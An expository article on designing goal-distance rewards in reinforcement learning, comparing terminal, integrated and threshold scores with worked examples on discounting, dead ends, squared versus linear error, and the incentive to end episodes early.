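# Terminal, integrated and threshold goal-distance rewards in reinforcement learning

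## Distance to a goal as a reward, and three ways to score it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. Many tasks require the agent to get close to a goal, such as moving a robot hand to a cup or flying a drone to a landing pad. The obvious reward for these tasks is a function of the distance to the goal. But that distance changes over time, so the designer must decide which moments count, as well as whether a near miss earns any reward. These decisions can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

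Suppose an agent stands on a straight line, ten units from a goal. The state describes the agent's situation, which here is just its position. At each step the agent takes an action, such as moving one unit left or three units right, which leads to a new state and a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each of several actions. An episode is one run from the starting point until everything stops and resets, and a trajectory is the path of states along the way.

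Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r_t is the reward for step t and the episode lasts T steps, the return is

G = r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 all rewards weigh the same. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal contributes 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 if the agent arrives on step 5 and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 if it arrives on step 10, so discounting alone is a reason to hurry. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest expected return, the average over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy.

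The environment determines the states, the actions and the transitions between states, but someone has to write the reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For a task with a definite goal, they describe two standard ways to do this. The agent can receive a reward only when it reaches the goal, or the reward can be the negative of its distance to the goal.

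### Which distance

The distance to the goal, d, is a number that depends on the current state and is zero at the goal. It can be measured as the straight-line distance, the length of the shortest route, or the number of steps remaining. These are equal for an agent that moves one unit at a time on an open line, but they differ in almost every other setting.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds where the goal is six columns and six rows from the start. The straight-line distance is √72, about 8.5, but the agent cannot move diagonally, so its shortest route is 12 cells long. Each turn also takes an action, and the agent must turn at least once, so reaching the goal takes at least 13 steps.

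A difference in size like this one does little harm by itself, but a disagreement between two distances about which way is closer causes problems. If the goal is just behind a wall, walking up to the wall lowers the straight-line distance, while walking round it raises that distance for a while. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) reports this failure in a maze with an S-shaped solution, where a robot with a straight-line reward walked towards the goal and pressed itself against the nearest wall. The remedy was to place ten waypoints along the known route and reward progress through them. In *ScanDreamer* (2026), a system for flying a quadrotor, the reward follows the shortest-path distance on the map that the quadrotor builds as it flies, so flying into a dead end and out again earns no net reward.

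Computing the shortest-path distance requires a map. For the indoor navigation task in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), this is the true map of the building, which is needed only during training because a trained agent acts without seeing its reward. Meeting this requirement can be worthwhile. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a drone experiment in which, at the highest speed tested, 9 metres per second, the success rate was zero with the straight-line distance and 43.75% with the shortest-path distance. They are more cautious about the older maze studies. In one well-known case the agent got stuck, but the reward was mostly the negative distance at the end of each episode, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was the kind of distance or the way the reward was given.

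The number of steps remaining is the distance measure that most closely reflects what the agent can do. In *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2026) use the minimum action distance, which is the fewest actions that lead from one state to another. If actions have deterministic results, this is the length of the shortest path through the graph of states. If results are random, it is a lower bound on the expected number of actions. Unlike straight-line distance, it can be asymmetric. For example, a robot might drop off a ledge in one step but need thirty to climb back.

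The number of steps to the goal can also fall as the physical distance grows. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine sits in a valley and can reach the top of the right-hand hill only by first backing up the left-hand one to gain speed. Backing up takes the car farther from the goal, both in a straight line and along the road, but leaves fewer steps to reach it.

The drawback is that the agent's designers usually don't know this number and have to estimate it from experience. Steccanella and colleagues note that learned estimates tend to be good for nearby states and unreliable over long ranges, which is a problem for a reward meant to guide an agent from far away. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) points out that the expected number of steps also depends on the policy, so the same state can be at different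 distances from the goal under a clumsy policy and an optimal one.

The three scores are computed the same way for all these distances. But an agent that presses against a wall may be maximising its reward, in which case the fault is in d rather than in the scoring.

### When the episode ends

Some episodes end when the agent gets close enough to the goal, while others always run until a time limit. The same reward formula can have quite different effects in the two cases, because an episode that ends on arrival gives no rewards or penalties for later steps.

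*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. In one, the task itself lasts a fixed period, and the time left is part of the state because the best action can depend on it. The paper's smallest example has two states. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

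In other cases the task has no natural end, and the time limit only serves to reset the agent and vary its experience. Pardo and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm should then treat a timeout as an interruption, estimate the rewards that would have followed, and add that estimate to the rewards already collected.

### The three scores

Let d_t be the distance after step t, and T the last step. A terminal reward depends only on the distance when the episode ends:

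terminal score = −d_T

An integrated reward charges the agent for its distance at every step:

integrated score = −(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T)

A threshold reward also needs a tolerance ε, the largest distance that counts as reaching the goal. The designer can check for success at the end (d_T ≤ ε), count the steps that the agent spends with d_t ≤ ε, or use the time of first arrival, the smallest t for which d_t ≤ ε. Designers usually turn the time of first arrival into a reward by giving −1 per step until the agent is within ε of the goal and then ending the episode, which is known as the minimum-time reward.

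Terminal, integrated and threshold rewards reflect two separate choices. The first is whether to measure the distance once, at the end, or at every step. The second is whether the reward rises with any reduction in distance or depends only on whether the distance is within a tolerance.

| | Graded | Cut off at ε |
|---|---|---|
| Read at the end | terminal score | success at the end |
| Read at every step | integrated score | steps within ε; time of first arrival |

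The same two choices underlie the common distinction between sparse and dense rewards. A sparse reward changes only in rare states, such as success, while a dense reward changes from step to step. Sparse rewards are often the natural way to specify a task, but Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* that such rewards make training very slow and can keep it from converging, because an agent gets no information about where the goal is until it happens to reach it.

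The terminal score fits this vocabulary badly. It arrives once per episode, which looks sparse, yet any change in the final distance, however small, changes the score. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, have a cleaner way to put it. A reward is temporally sparse if it comes only after a long run of actions, and spatially sparse if few outcomes earn much. In their model an agent chases a target and gets, apart from a charge for effort, a reward proportional to

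exp(−κ·d_T²/2)

which depends on the final distance alone. When κ is large, this is close to a threshold: the agent has to finish within about 1/√κ of the target to earn much. When κ is small, it behaves like a graded penalty on the squared distance. Vastola and Rajan could therefore vary the cut-off while still reading the distance only at the end, and they found that the cut-off did the damage. Spatial sparsity could slow learning exponentially, whereas temporal sparsity added only a fairly short phase in which the agent tidied up its path. The model is a simple one in which the agent commits to all its moves in advance, so the result may not carry over to agents that react as they go.

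A reward graded by distance can also follow different curves. Selder and colleagues, who trained simulated human arms to point at and press things, tried the plain distance, its square, and an exponential version that is nearly flat far from the target. Another option is an inverse-distance reward such as 1/(1+d), which rises more and more steeply as the agent approaches the goal.

In practice, designers often combine the scores. The robot-arm task in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a reward of −d_t at every step and a one-time bonus when the arm comes within 3 centimetres of the goal, which ends the episode. Selder and colleagues found that the distance term guided the movement and the bonus led the agent to finish the task. Without a large enough bonus, a simulated finger could move to the button and never press it. Adding rewards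 to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is optimal.

### One start, three trajectories

How far the scores can disagree is easiest to see with numbers. Three agents start at distance 10 and take ten steps each, with no early ending and γ = 1. Their distances after each step are:

- A: 7, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- B: 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0
- C: 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10

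A covers most of the distance quickly but stops just short of the goal. B moves slowly and reaches the goal just as the episode ends. C passes through the goal and ends as far from it as it started.

| Score | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final distance | 1 | 0 | 10 | B |
| Sum of distances | 19 | 45 | 50 | A |
| First arrival, ε = 0.5 | never | step 10 | step 5 | C |
| First arrival, ε = 1 | step 3 | step 9 | step 5 | A |
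| Steps within ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B and C |
| Steps within ε = 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | A |

Each trajectory ranks first under at least one reasonable score. For the same trajectories, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 1 changes A from the only one that fails to reach the goal to the one that reaches it fastest.

The discount factor and the termination rule also affect how the trajectories compare. If the sum of distances is discounted at γ = 0.9, B's total is about 34.9 and C's is about 31.6. C now beats B because most of its wandering comes late, when distances are weighted less. If γ stays at 1 but the episode ends when the agent comes within 0.5 of the goal, C stops at step 5, before its retreat. Its final distance is then 0, equal to B's, and its sum is 20, almost equal to A's.

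The minimum-time reward has its own problem here because it can give A and B the same score. With ε = 0.5 and a penalty of 1 for every step up to and including arrival, B scores −10 because it arrives on the last step. A never arrives, but it also scores −10 if counting simply stops at the time limit. Treating the timeout as an interruption, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks without a natural end, would separate the two scores by adding the expected penalty for the steps A still needs.

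Different returns generally rank trajectories differently and make different policies optimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, therefore suggests testing a reward by picking two trajectories whose order people would confidently agree on, then computing whether the return ranks them the same way. The paper's example compares a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that stays safely where it is. A mismatch reveals a flaw in the reward before anyone trains an agent on it, although it does not by itself show how serious the flaw is.

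How good trajectories A, B and C are depends on the task. An achievement goal is a state to bring about once, such as having the parcel delivered or being out of the maze. A maintenance goal is a state to keep up, and to restore after a disturbance, such as a pole balanced upright or a drone hovering over a spot. If the agent only has to touch the goal, C is excellent and A is useless at the stricter tolerance. If it has to stay near the goal, C is close to the worst trajectory available, and A is good if a distance of 1 is near enough.

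Scoring the time of first arrival expresses an achievement goal, while counting steps within the tolerance expresses a maintenance goal. Both can use the same reward per step, 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside, and differ only in when the episode ends. If it ends on arrival, the agent can collect the reward of 1 only once, and its training doesn't distinguish between slowing to a stop at the goal and passing through it at full speed.

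## Scoring only the final distance

A terminal reward gives the agent −d_T at the end of the episode and nothing before. Trajectories that end at the same distance from the goal therefore earn the same return however they got there, so trajectory B's delay did not lower its return.

Even a simple task can have many optimal action sequences when only the final distance is scored. Suppose the agent starts ten units from the goal on a line, and at each step it can move one unit left, move one unit right or stay put. With ten steps, only one sequence ends on the goal. With twelve steps, 78 do, and with twenty, about 8.5 million do, all of them optimal. Some go straight to the goal and wait there, while others wait first, or overshoot and come back. If every episode lasts T steps, discounting does not break these ties, because it multiplies every final score by the same γ^(T−1).

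A reward based only on final distance does not measure speed, effort or damage either. A robot hand can knock over a glass on its way to the cup without losing any reward, unless the designer adds a term for the glass. The maze reward in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a term for route length. Half of the reward depends on the shortest-path distance from the agent's final cell to the goal. Only agents that reach the goal earn any of the other half, which shrinks in proportion to the length of their route. If the shortest route takes 20 moves, an agent that stops 5 moves short earns 0.375, one that arrives after 40 moves earns 0.75, and one that arrives after 20 earns 1.

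### Time remaining, and choosing when to stop

Under a terminal reward, the best action in a given place depends on how much time is left. On the line, the agent's slack is the number of steps remaining minus its distance to the goal. A move towards the goal leaves the slack unchanged, staying put uses one unit, and a move away uses two. Any action is optimal as long as the slack doesn't fall below zero. So an agent at distance ten with twenty steps left can take a step away from the goal and still end there, but with ten steps left it must move towards the goal every time. If moves sometimes fail, the agent does better to go early and wait at the goal, because the spare steps let it retry failed moves.

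*Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) states that when a process's transitions and rewards don't change over time, its optimal policies can depend on time if it has a fixed end, but need not if it goes on forever. The dependence appears as the end approaches.

Pardo and colleagues built an example in which the agent drives a car stuck in a queue, nine slots from an exit, and is rewarded only for reaching the exit in time. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking gives a 0.8 chance of reaching the exit, against 0.5 for staying in the queue. With two steps left, staying in the queue first is slightly better, at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, against 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88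 for overtaking first. When they trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), those that received the remaining time as an input learned to take more risks when time was short, while the others settled on various inferior strategies, depending on the random seed.

A deadline also makes whatever happens afterwards irrelevant. In another experiment by Pardo and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot had to travel as far as it could in a fixed time. It learned to hop along and then throw itself forward at the end, since a fall that late did not reduce its reward. They call this a "photo finish".

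The incentives are different if the agent can end the episode itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) points out that when the end depends on the trajectory, the length of the episode depends on the policy. Discounting then matters because it weights the final reward by when the episode ends. Adding a constant to the reward also matters, although it doesn't change the incentives when all episodes are equally long.

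Suppose the agent on the line can stop at any time, and γ = 0.9. With a final reward of −d_T, stopping at once earns −10 and walking to the goal first earns 0, so the agent walks. If the designer adds 20 to keep the rewards positive, stopping at once earns 10 and walking to the goal earns only 20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 7, so the agent stays where it is. The original reward also fails if a wall keeps the agent from getting closer than 3 units, because every step of delay shrinks the penalty and the agent does best never to stop.

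It is different again if the episode can end at any moment without warning. If it ends with probability p after each step, the expected final score is

−p·[d_1 + (1−p)·d_2 + (1−p)²·d_3 + …]

This is p times the integrated score with a discount factor of 1−p. An agent that cannot predict when the episode will end therefore has a reason to get close to the goal quickly and stay close, even though its reward depends only on the final distance.

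### One number for many actions

A final score doesn't show which moves were good, and working this out is called the credit assignment problem. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, makes every action in an episode more likely if the episode went better than usual. Suppose the agent makes eight moves towards the goal and two away from it, and ends 4 units from the goal when its average is 5. The update reinforces the two bad moves along with the eight good ones. Over many episodes this averages out, since bad moves turn up more often in episodes that end badly.

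The number of episodes needed to detect the effect of one move depends on how much the other moves vary. Reversing one move shifts the final position by 2 units. In a ten-step episode, if the other nine moves are random steps left or right, they spread the final position with a standard deviation of 3 units. In a hundred-step episode, the other 99 spread it by about 10. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of this spread, so it is roughly proportional to the length of the episode, which is a significant but manageable increase.

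The theory partly supports this. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from one number per episode. The data it needs grows as the cube of the episode's length, and the guarantee is useful only if the situations that different policies lead to are not too diverse. They also construct a two-step problem that is easy if the agent sees the reward for each step. If it sees only the total, the data required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the reward function.

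I don't want the exponential case to sound like a result about distance.

In that problem, the agent sees only the sum of two unknown rewards and cannot tell how much each step contributed. A terminal distance reward avoids this ambiguity because every reward before the last is zero.

Credit assignment is still an active field. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey limited to language models, covers 56 core methods from January 2024 to July 2026.

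### How the endpoint and the path are learned

Training time also depends on how far from the target the agent's first attempts land. Vastola and Rajan worked this out for an agent that moves in D dimensions and chooses M velocities in advance, u_1 to u_M, each lasting for a time Δt. Its return is

G = −(α/2)·(|u_1|² + … + |u_M|²)·Δt + g·(κ/2π)^(D/2)·exp(−κ·d_T²/2)

The first part penalizes effort, and α sets how heavily. The second part rewards ending near the target, and g sets the size of that reward.

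The agent explores by adding random noise to its moves, so its endpoints scatter around the one it aims for. If the noise is equal in all directions, the quantity that governs learning is

p_hit = (β/2π)^(D/2)·exp(−β·e²/2)

where e is the distance from the intended endpoint to the target, and 1/β is 1/κ plus the variance of the endpoint in each direction. Vastola and Rajan call this the hitting probability, although strictly it is a probability density. More exploration makes the target effectively wider.

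Leaving effort aside, training moves the intended endpoint towards the target at a rate proportional to e·p_hit. Within about one effective width of the target, 1/√β, the hitting probability hardly changes and the error shrinks by a nearly constant fraction per unit of training. Farther out, the exponential factor dominates and learning almost stops, because the agent so rarely earns any of the prize. From a large initial error e_0, the learning time is roughly proportional to

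exp(β·e_0²/2)/e_0²

Starting five effective widths away instead of four makes training take about fifty times as long. Errors in separate dimensions add up in e_0², so training time also grows exponentially with D.

The formula doesn't include the number of time steps, provided that the initial spread of endpoints doesn't grow with that number. The final-distance reward depends only on the sum of the moves, so training shifts them all by the same amount. Suppose an agent makes two moves, of 8 and 0 units, towards a target 10 units away. Training on this reward alone adds 1 unit to each, giving 9 and 1. The agent now reaches the target, and nothing pushes it to even out the moves.

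The effort cost pushes the agent to straighten its path, but slowly. Near the target, the endpoint error shrinks at a rate set by both the terminal reward and the effort cost, while the differences between moves shrink at a rate set by the effort cost alone. In a simulation with ten moves in two dimensions, the agent first reached the target by a crooked path and then straightened it until all ten velocities were equal, which takes the least effort. Without an effort cost (α = 0), the path would have stayed crooked. The path produced by a purely terminal reward therefore depends partly on the agent's initial policy.

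The result about time steps assumes that each update averages over many episodes, which removes the noise from the other moves, and that the target stays equally far away as the number of steps increases. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of H+2 states where the second assumption fails. Each state has four actions, and the only reward is at the far end. If the agent starts with less than a one-in-four chance of taking the right action in each state, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the training updates, is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for long chains. At H = 1,000, this is below 10⁻¹¹⁹.

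Learning difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps here because extra steps put the reward farther out of reach. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, a longer chain makes the reward spatially sparser as well as later. The bound applies only to methods that follow the gradient. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the chain with a manageable amount of data.

Vastola and Rajan show that better exploration also helps in their model. If the agent explores more widely when it is far from the target, the learning time grows with the cube of the initial error instead of exponentially. However, the ideal noise lies along the line from the current endpoint to the target, so computing it requires knowing where the target is. Exploration can widen in a similar way without this knowledge when the target varies a lot between episodes and the agent observes features that predict the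 target's position.

### Dead ends

The plain reward −d_T has no flat region far from the goal, since every unit of distance counts the same. Its weakness is local optima, policies that no small change improves, which arise wherever the agent must move away from the goal before reaching it.

Suppose a dead end is 2 units from the goal in a straight line, and the six moves around the wall take the agent to distances of 3, 5, 8, 6, 3 and 0. An agent that completes only part of this route scores worse than one that stays at the dead end. If the agent has a one-in-four chance of making each correct move at random, it completes the route once in 4,096 attempts on average, and the partial attempts teach it to stay put. Rewarding each step's reduction in distance doesn't remove the trap, because those rewards add up to almost the same thing as the final distance. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput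 Environments* (2025) used such a reward in a G-shaped maze and describes the resulting local optimum as difficult to escape.

Measuring distance along the route would solve the problem, but a learned estimate may not be accurate enough. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the proposed method's learned distances in a U-shaped maze matched the true route lengths better than a competing method's in all five runs. The runs varied more in whether reducing the learned distance led to the right first move. A learned distance can therefore rank states well overall but still lead the agent the wrong way at a wall.

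Jiang and Qin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, estimated the number of steps to the goal and searched for "bridge points", intermediate states that seem to shorten the route. The agent heads first for the bridge point and then for the goal. If the step counts were exact, no such point could exist, because a route through an intermediate state can't be shorter than the shortest route. The search therefore works by finding places where the estimates are inconsistent.

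Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, tried to escape dead ends while still using straight-line distance. Their basic reward was 1 for ending within a tolerance of the goal and −d_T otherwise. On a warped circular track with a five-step limit, an agent trained with this reward got stuck at a nearby point where every small move increased its distance to the goal. Adding a reward for ending far from that point fixed the problem, but the designers had to know where the point was.

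Their general method, Sibling Rivalry, finds such points from the agent's own behaviour. It runs the same policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. For a run that misses the goal, the reward is

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other run's endpoint)

If both runs end in the same dead end, about 2 units from the goal, each earns about −2. If one run ends 2 units from the goal and the other ends 6 units from it, with 7 units between them, both earn 0. To keep training from reinforcing the dead end, the method also uses the run closer to the goal in the update only if it reached the goal or ended near the other run.

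Trott and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 maze for a simulated point and a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot, with five training runs per method in each. PPO with the plain distance reward never reached the goal in either maze. In the first, it consistently ended up in a corridor at the top. With Sibling Rivalry, PPO reached the goal in all five runs in both mazes. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed runs by treating the places they reached as goals, succeeded in one run in the first maze and three in the second. A curiosity method, which rewards surprising outcomes, succeeded in two runs in the second maze.

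Five runs is a small sample, but the difference between none succeeding and all succeeding is hard to attribute to chance. The method needs tuning, because success in the longest U-shaped mazes depended strongly on how close the two endpoints had to be for the closer run to count. When this distance limit was too large in the 10-by-10 maze, the agent went back to the corridor.

Evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best-scoring controllers, can get stuck in the same way, even though they don't use gradients. In earlier experiments, a simulated robot had to cross a maze whose dead ends came close to the goal. Selection by final distance solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection in 4. Selection for novelty, which favoured robots that ended far from where others had ended, solved it in 39. Novelty also depended only on the endpoint, so the problem came from using distance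 to the goal, not from measuring it only at the end. But novelty needs a confined space. With two outer walls removed, robots could score well by wandering off, and selection for novelty succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for final distance.

A local optimum can appear even where no detour is necessary. In another task from Trott and colleagues, an agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a target picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, and the agent could finish without ever increasing it. But if the picture has, say, 20 lit pixels out of 169, a random switch on the blank grid is wrong 88% of the time. PPO with the final-distance reward quickly learned not to switch any pixels and never made progress. A deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action, gradually learned the task when it received the distance reward at every step,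 but never learned it when the same reward came only at the end.

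## Adding up the distance over the episode

Under an integrated reward, the return is minus the area under a graph of distance against time, so delay lowers it. An agent that waits one step at distance 10 before setting off gets a return 10 lower than one that leaves at once. In the twenty-step task on the line, about 8.5 million action sequences tie for the best final distance, but only walking straight to the goal and staying there gives the lowest total distance.

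Each unit of progress toward the goal reduces the penalty by 1 on every remaining step, as long as the agent keeps it. In a ten-step episode, a unit gained on the first step reduces the total penalty by 10, and a unit gained on the last step reduces it by 1. This is why trajectory A, which moved quickly to distance 1 and stopped, had a total penalty of only 19, while B, which moved slowly but reached the goal, had a total penalty of 45.

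A's lead depends on the length of the episode. If both agents stay where they are after step 10, A's total grows by 1 per step and B's doesn't change, so the totals are equal at step 36 and B's is lower after that. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020), which bases a reward on summed error, similarly warns that the sum is a useful measure only if it covers enough time for the system to settle.

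Discounting reduces the value of a precise finish. An agent that stays at distance d forever accumulates a total penalty of only d/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, A's total over an endless episode is 18.7 and B's is 34.9, so A keeps the lower total however long the episode runs. At γ = 0.99, A's total is about 109 and B's is about 44. The steps after the 22nd together carry less than a tenth of the weight at γ = 0.9, while at γ = 0.99 that point comes at step 230.

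An agent that can both approach the goal quickly and cover the last unit of distance should do so, whatever the discount factor. The choice between A and B arises when moving fast makes the agent less accurate, as with a heavy robot arm that cannot brake precisely.

### Linear and squared distance

Many designers add up the squared distance instead, which gives more weight to large errors and weakens the incentive to move closer when the agent is already near the goal. Moving from a distance of 10 to 9 then reduces the per-step penalty by 19 instead of 1. Moving from 1 to 0 reduces it by 1 either way, and moving from 0.1 to 0 reduces it by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

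NPTEL's *Module 4 : Feedback controller* recommends squared error for large deviations and absolute error for deviations below 1, because squaring makes those smaller. But that boundary depends on the units. Half a metre squared is 0.25, while the same distance expressed as 50 centimetres gives 2,500. The size of the distance term relative to the rest of the reward is what matters.

Suppose that staying close to the goal takes effort, and that an agent at a distance d between 0 and 1 receives an effort penalty of 0.2 × (1−d) per step on top of the distance penalty. With plain distance, the total penalty per step is d + 0.2 × (1−d), which is lowest at the goal. With squared distance, it is d² + 0.2 × (1−d), which is lowest at d = 0.1, so the agent does best to stop short of the goal. If the effort rate rises from 0.2 to 1.2, the best distance becomes 1 with plain distance and 0.6 with squared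 distance.

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained agents to settle a simulated car at a set gap behind another car moving at constant speed. One reward penalized the squares of the gap error, the control input and the rate of change of acceleration, and the other penalized their absolute values. The agent trained on squares ended 0.27 metres from the correct gap, and the one trained on absolute values ended 0.0029 metres from it. But absolute values gave a jerkier ride, with sharp peaks in the rate of change of acceleration.

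The best policy for the squared reward does not have this error. An optimiser that computed the best trajectory directly finished within a millionth of a metre of the correct gap. The trained agent stopped short because the remaining error reduced its return so little. Its return was −9.24, against −9.12 for the optimiser. With the weights used in the experiment, an error of 0.27 metres lowers the reward by about 0.0001 per step if the error is squared and by 0.006 if its absolute value is used.

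Wang and colleagues recovered most of the precision by keeping the squares and adding a penalty for error accumulated after step 125. This cut the final error to 0.0073 metres without the sharp peaks. When they accumulated the error from the start instead, training became very slow and sometimes failed to converge.

### Error integrals in control engineering

Control engineers have long used scores of this kind. They change a system's target abruptly, record the error e(t) between its output and the new target, and add up the error over time. Three standard scores, all of which the engineer tries to minimise, are:

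- integral absolute error, IAE = ∫ |e(t)| dt
- integral squared error, ISE = ∫ e(t)² dt
- integral time-weighted absolute error, ITAE = ∫ t·|e(t)| dt

Without the absolute value, errors above and below the target would cancel. Caltech's *Other Time Domain Specifications* notes that the integral of the signed error is zero for a system that oscillates forever. An integrated distance reward avoids this problem because distances are never negative.

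According to VisSim's *Measures of controlled system performance*, minimising ISE tends to give a fast response followed by small, lasting oscillations. Minimising IAE gives a slower response with less oscillation, and minimising ITAE gives a sluggish start but the quickest settling. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional-order controller tuning via minimization of integral of time-weighted absolute error*, explain the ITAE result by how it weights error over time. ITAE gives little weight to the initial error, which no controller can avoid, and this removes the incentive for violent corrections that overshoot the target. Its heavy weight on later times penalises any error that remains.

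The three scores differ greatly in how long they favour trajectory A over B, if both agents stay where they are after step 10:

| Score | A after 10 steps | B after 10 steps | B draws level at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (IAE) | 19 | 45 | step 36 |
| Squared distance (ISE) | 73 | 285 | step 222 |
| Time-weighted distance (ITAE) | 67 | 165 | step 17 |

Graham and Lathrop (1953), in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, compared eight criteria for systems that respond to a single change and found ITAE clearly superior. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, also prefers ITAE for a single step change, but considers ISE suitable for targets that keep moving. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard optimal controller, also minimises squared error, together with squared control effort.

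Time weighting makes late steps count for more, the opposite of discounting. An agent trained on a time-weighted reward needs the current time step as an input, because the same distance lowers the reward more at step 50 than at step 5.

### When it pays to end the episode

Ending an episode is equivalent to receiving zero reward on every later step, so the agent gains by ending early if the rewards are negative and by delaying the end if they are positive. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a minimal test of this. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. It should keep alternating when every reward is +1 and end the episode immediately when every reward is −1.

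Designers sometimes use this effect deliberately. The reward for a walking robot in *HuMBLE* (2026) includes a constant bonus for every step, which discourages the robot from ending the episode early. In a task that ends on arrival, the same bonus can make an agent hover near the goal instead of reaching it.

Experiments in imitation learning show both effects. The agent's reward comes from a classifier that scores how closely its behaviour resembles an expert's, and the designer can make this reward always positive or always negative. In the grid worlds of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards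 led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards that could take either sign.

A reward of −d_t is never positive, so an agent can get a higher return by ending the episode without reaching the goal. Walking to the goal from distance 10 at one unit per step gives an undiscounted return of −(9 + 8 + … + 0) = −45. If the agent can crash immediately for a penalty below 45, crashing gives a higher return than walking to the goal.

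Walking to the goal from distance D gives a total reward of −D(D−1)/2, so the penalty needed to deter crashing grows with the square of the distance. It must exceed 190 for a start at distance 20 and 4,950 for a start at 100. With squared distance, the total reward for the walk is −285 from distance 10 and −328,350 from 100. The incentive to crash fades as the agent nears the goal. With plain distance and a penalty of 20, crashing gives a higher return than finishing only from a distance of 7 or more.

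These figures are for an agent that already knows how to reach the goal. An untrained agent that wanders for 100 steps at a distance of about 10 from the goal accumulates a penalty of about 1,000, so it does better by crashing early for a penalty of 500. Training can then reinforce crashing before the agent has ever reached the goal.

This may have happened in preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, where a simulated robot arm had to reach past two pillars. When collisions ended the episode, the agent without an extra reward term for keeping clear of the pillars eventually collided in 100% of training episodes. The cause is uncertain, but the reward in the final experiments subtracted 0.2 for a collision and 0.05 plus the distance for every step, so four steps reduced the total reward by more than a collision did. If the preliminary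 runs used similar values, the agent could have lost less reward by ending the episode quickly.

### Remedies for early crashes

One remedy is to run every episode for the same number of steps. *AnyBody* (2025), a set of robot-arm tasks, does this for reaching, so that the arm has to stay at the target and not just touch it. A fixed length removes the gain from ending early, but the episode then has to continue after a crash. The robot-arm experiment with the pillars therefore let the arm pass through them, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside. This is possible only in simulation, and it made the plain success rate useless as a measure of safety, because the rate stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of episodes.

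Another remedy is an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and which keeps charging it after the crash. If the agent crashes at distance 10 on the first step of a ten-step episode and then pays 10 per step, its total is 100, so walking to the goal for 45 is better. For an endless discounted episode, the designer can add the later charges to the last reward in one sum,

γ·r_end/(1−γ)

where r_end is the reward for each step after the end. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, used absorbing states in imitation learning, with a learned value for r_end instead of zero. They found this formula much less stable in practice than having the algorithm learn from the repeated steps.

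Penalizing the agent for the distance at which it crashed does not account for the damage. A crash at distance 1 brings a penalty of only 1 per step from then on, the same as parking safely at that distance, so the designer still needs a separate penalty for the crash itself.

A large enough penalty can also solve the problem without an absorbing state. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated car loses 500 for a crash and 100 for a minor collision, far more than it can gain from the rewards for moving.

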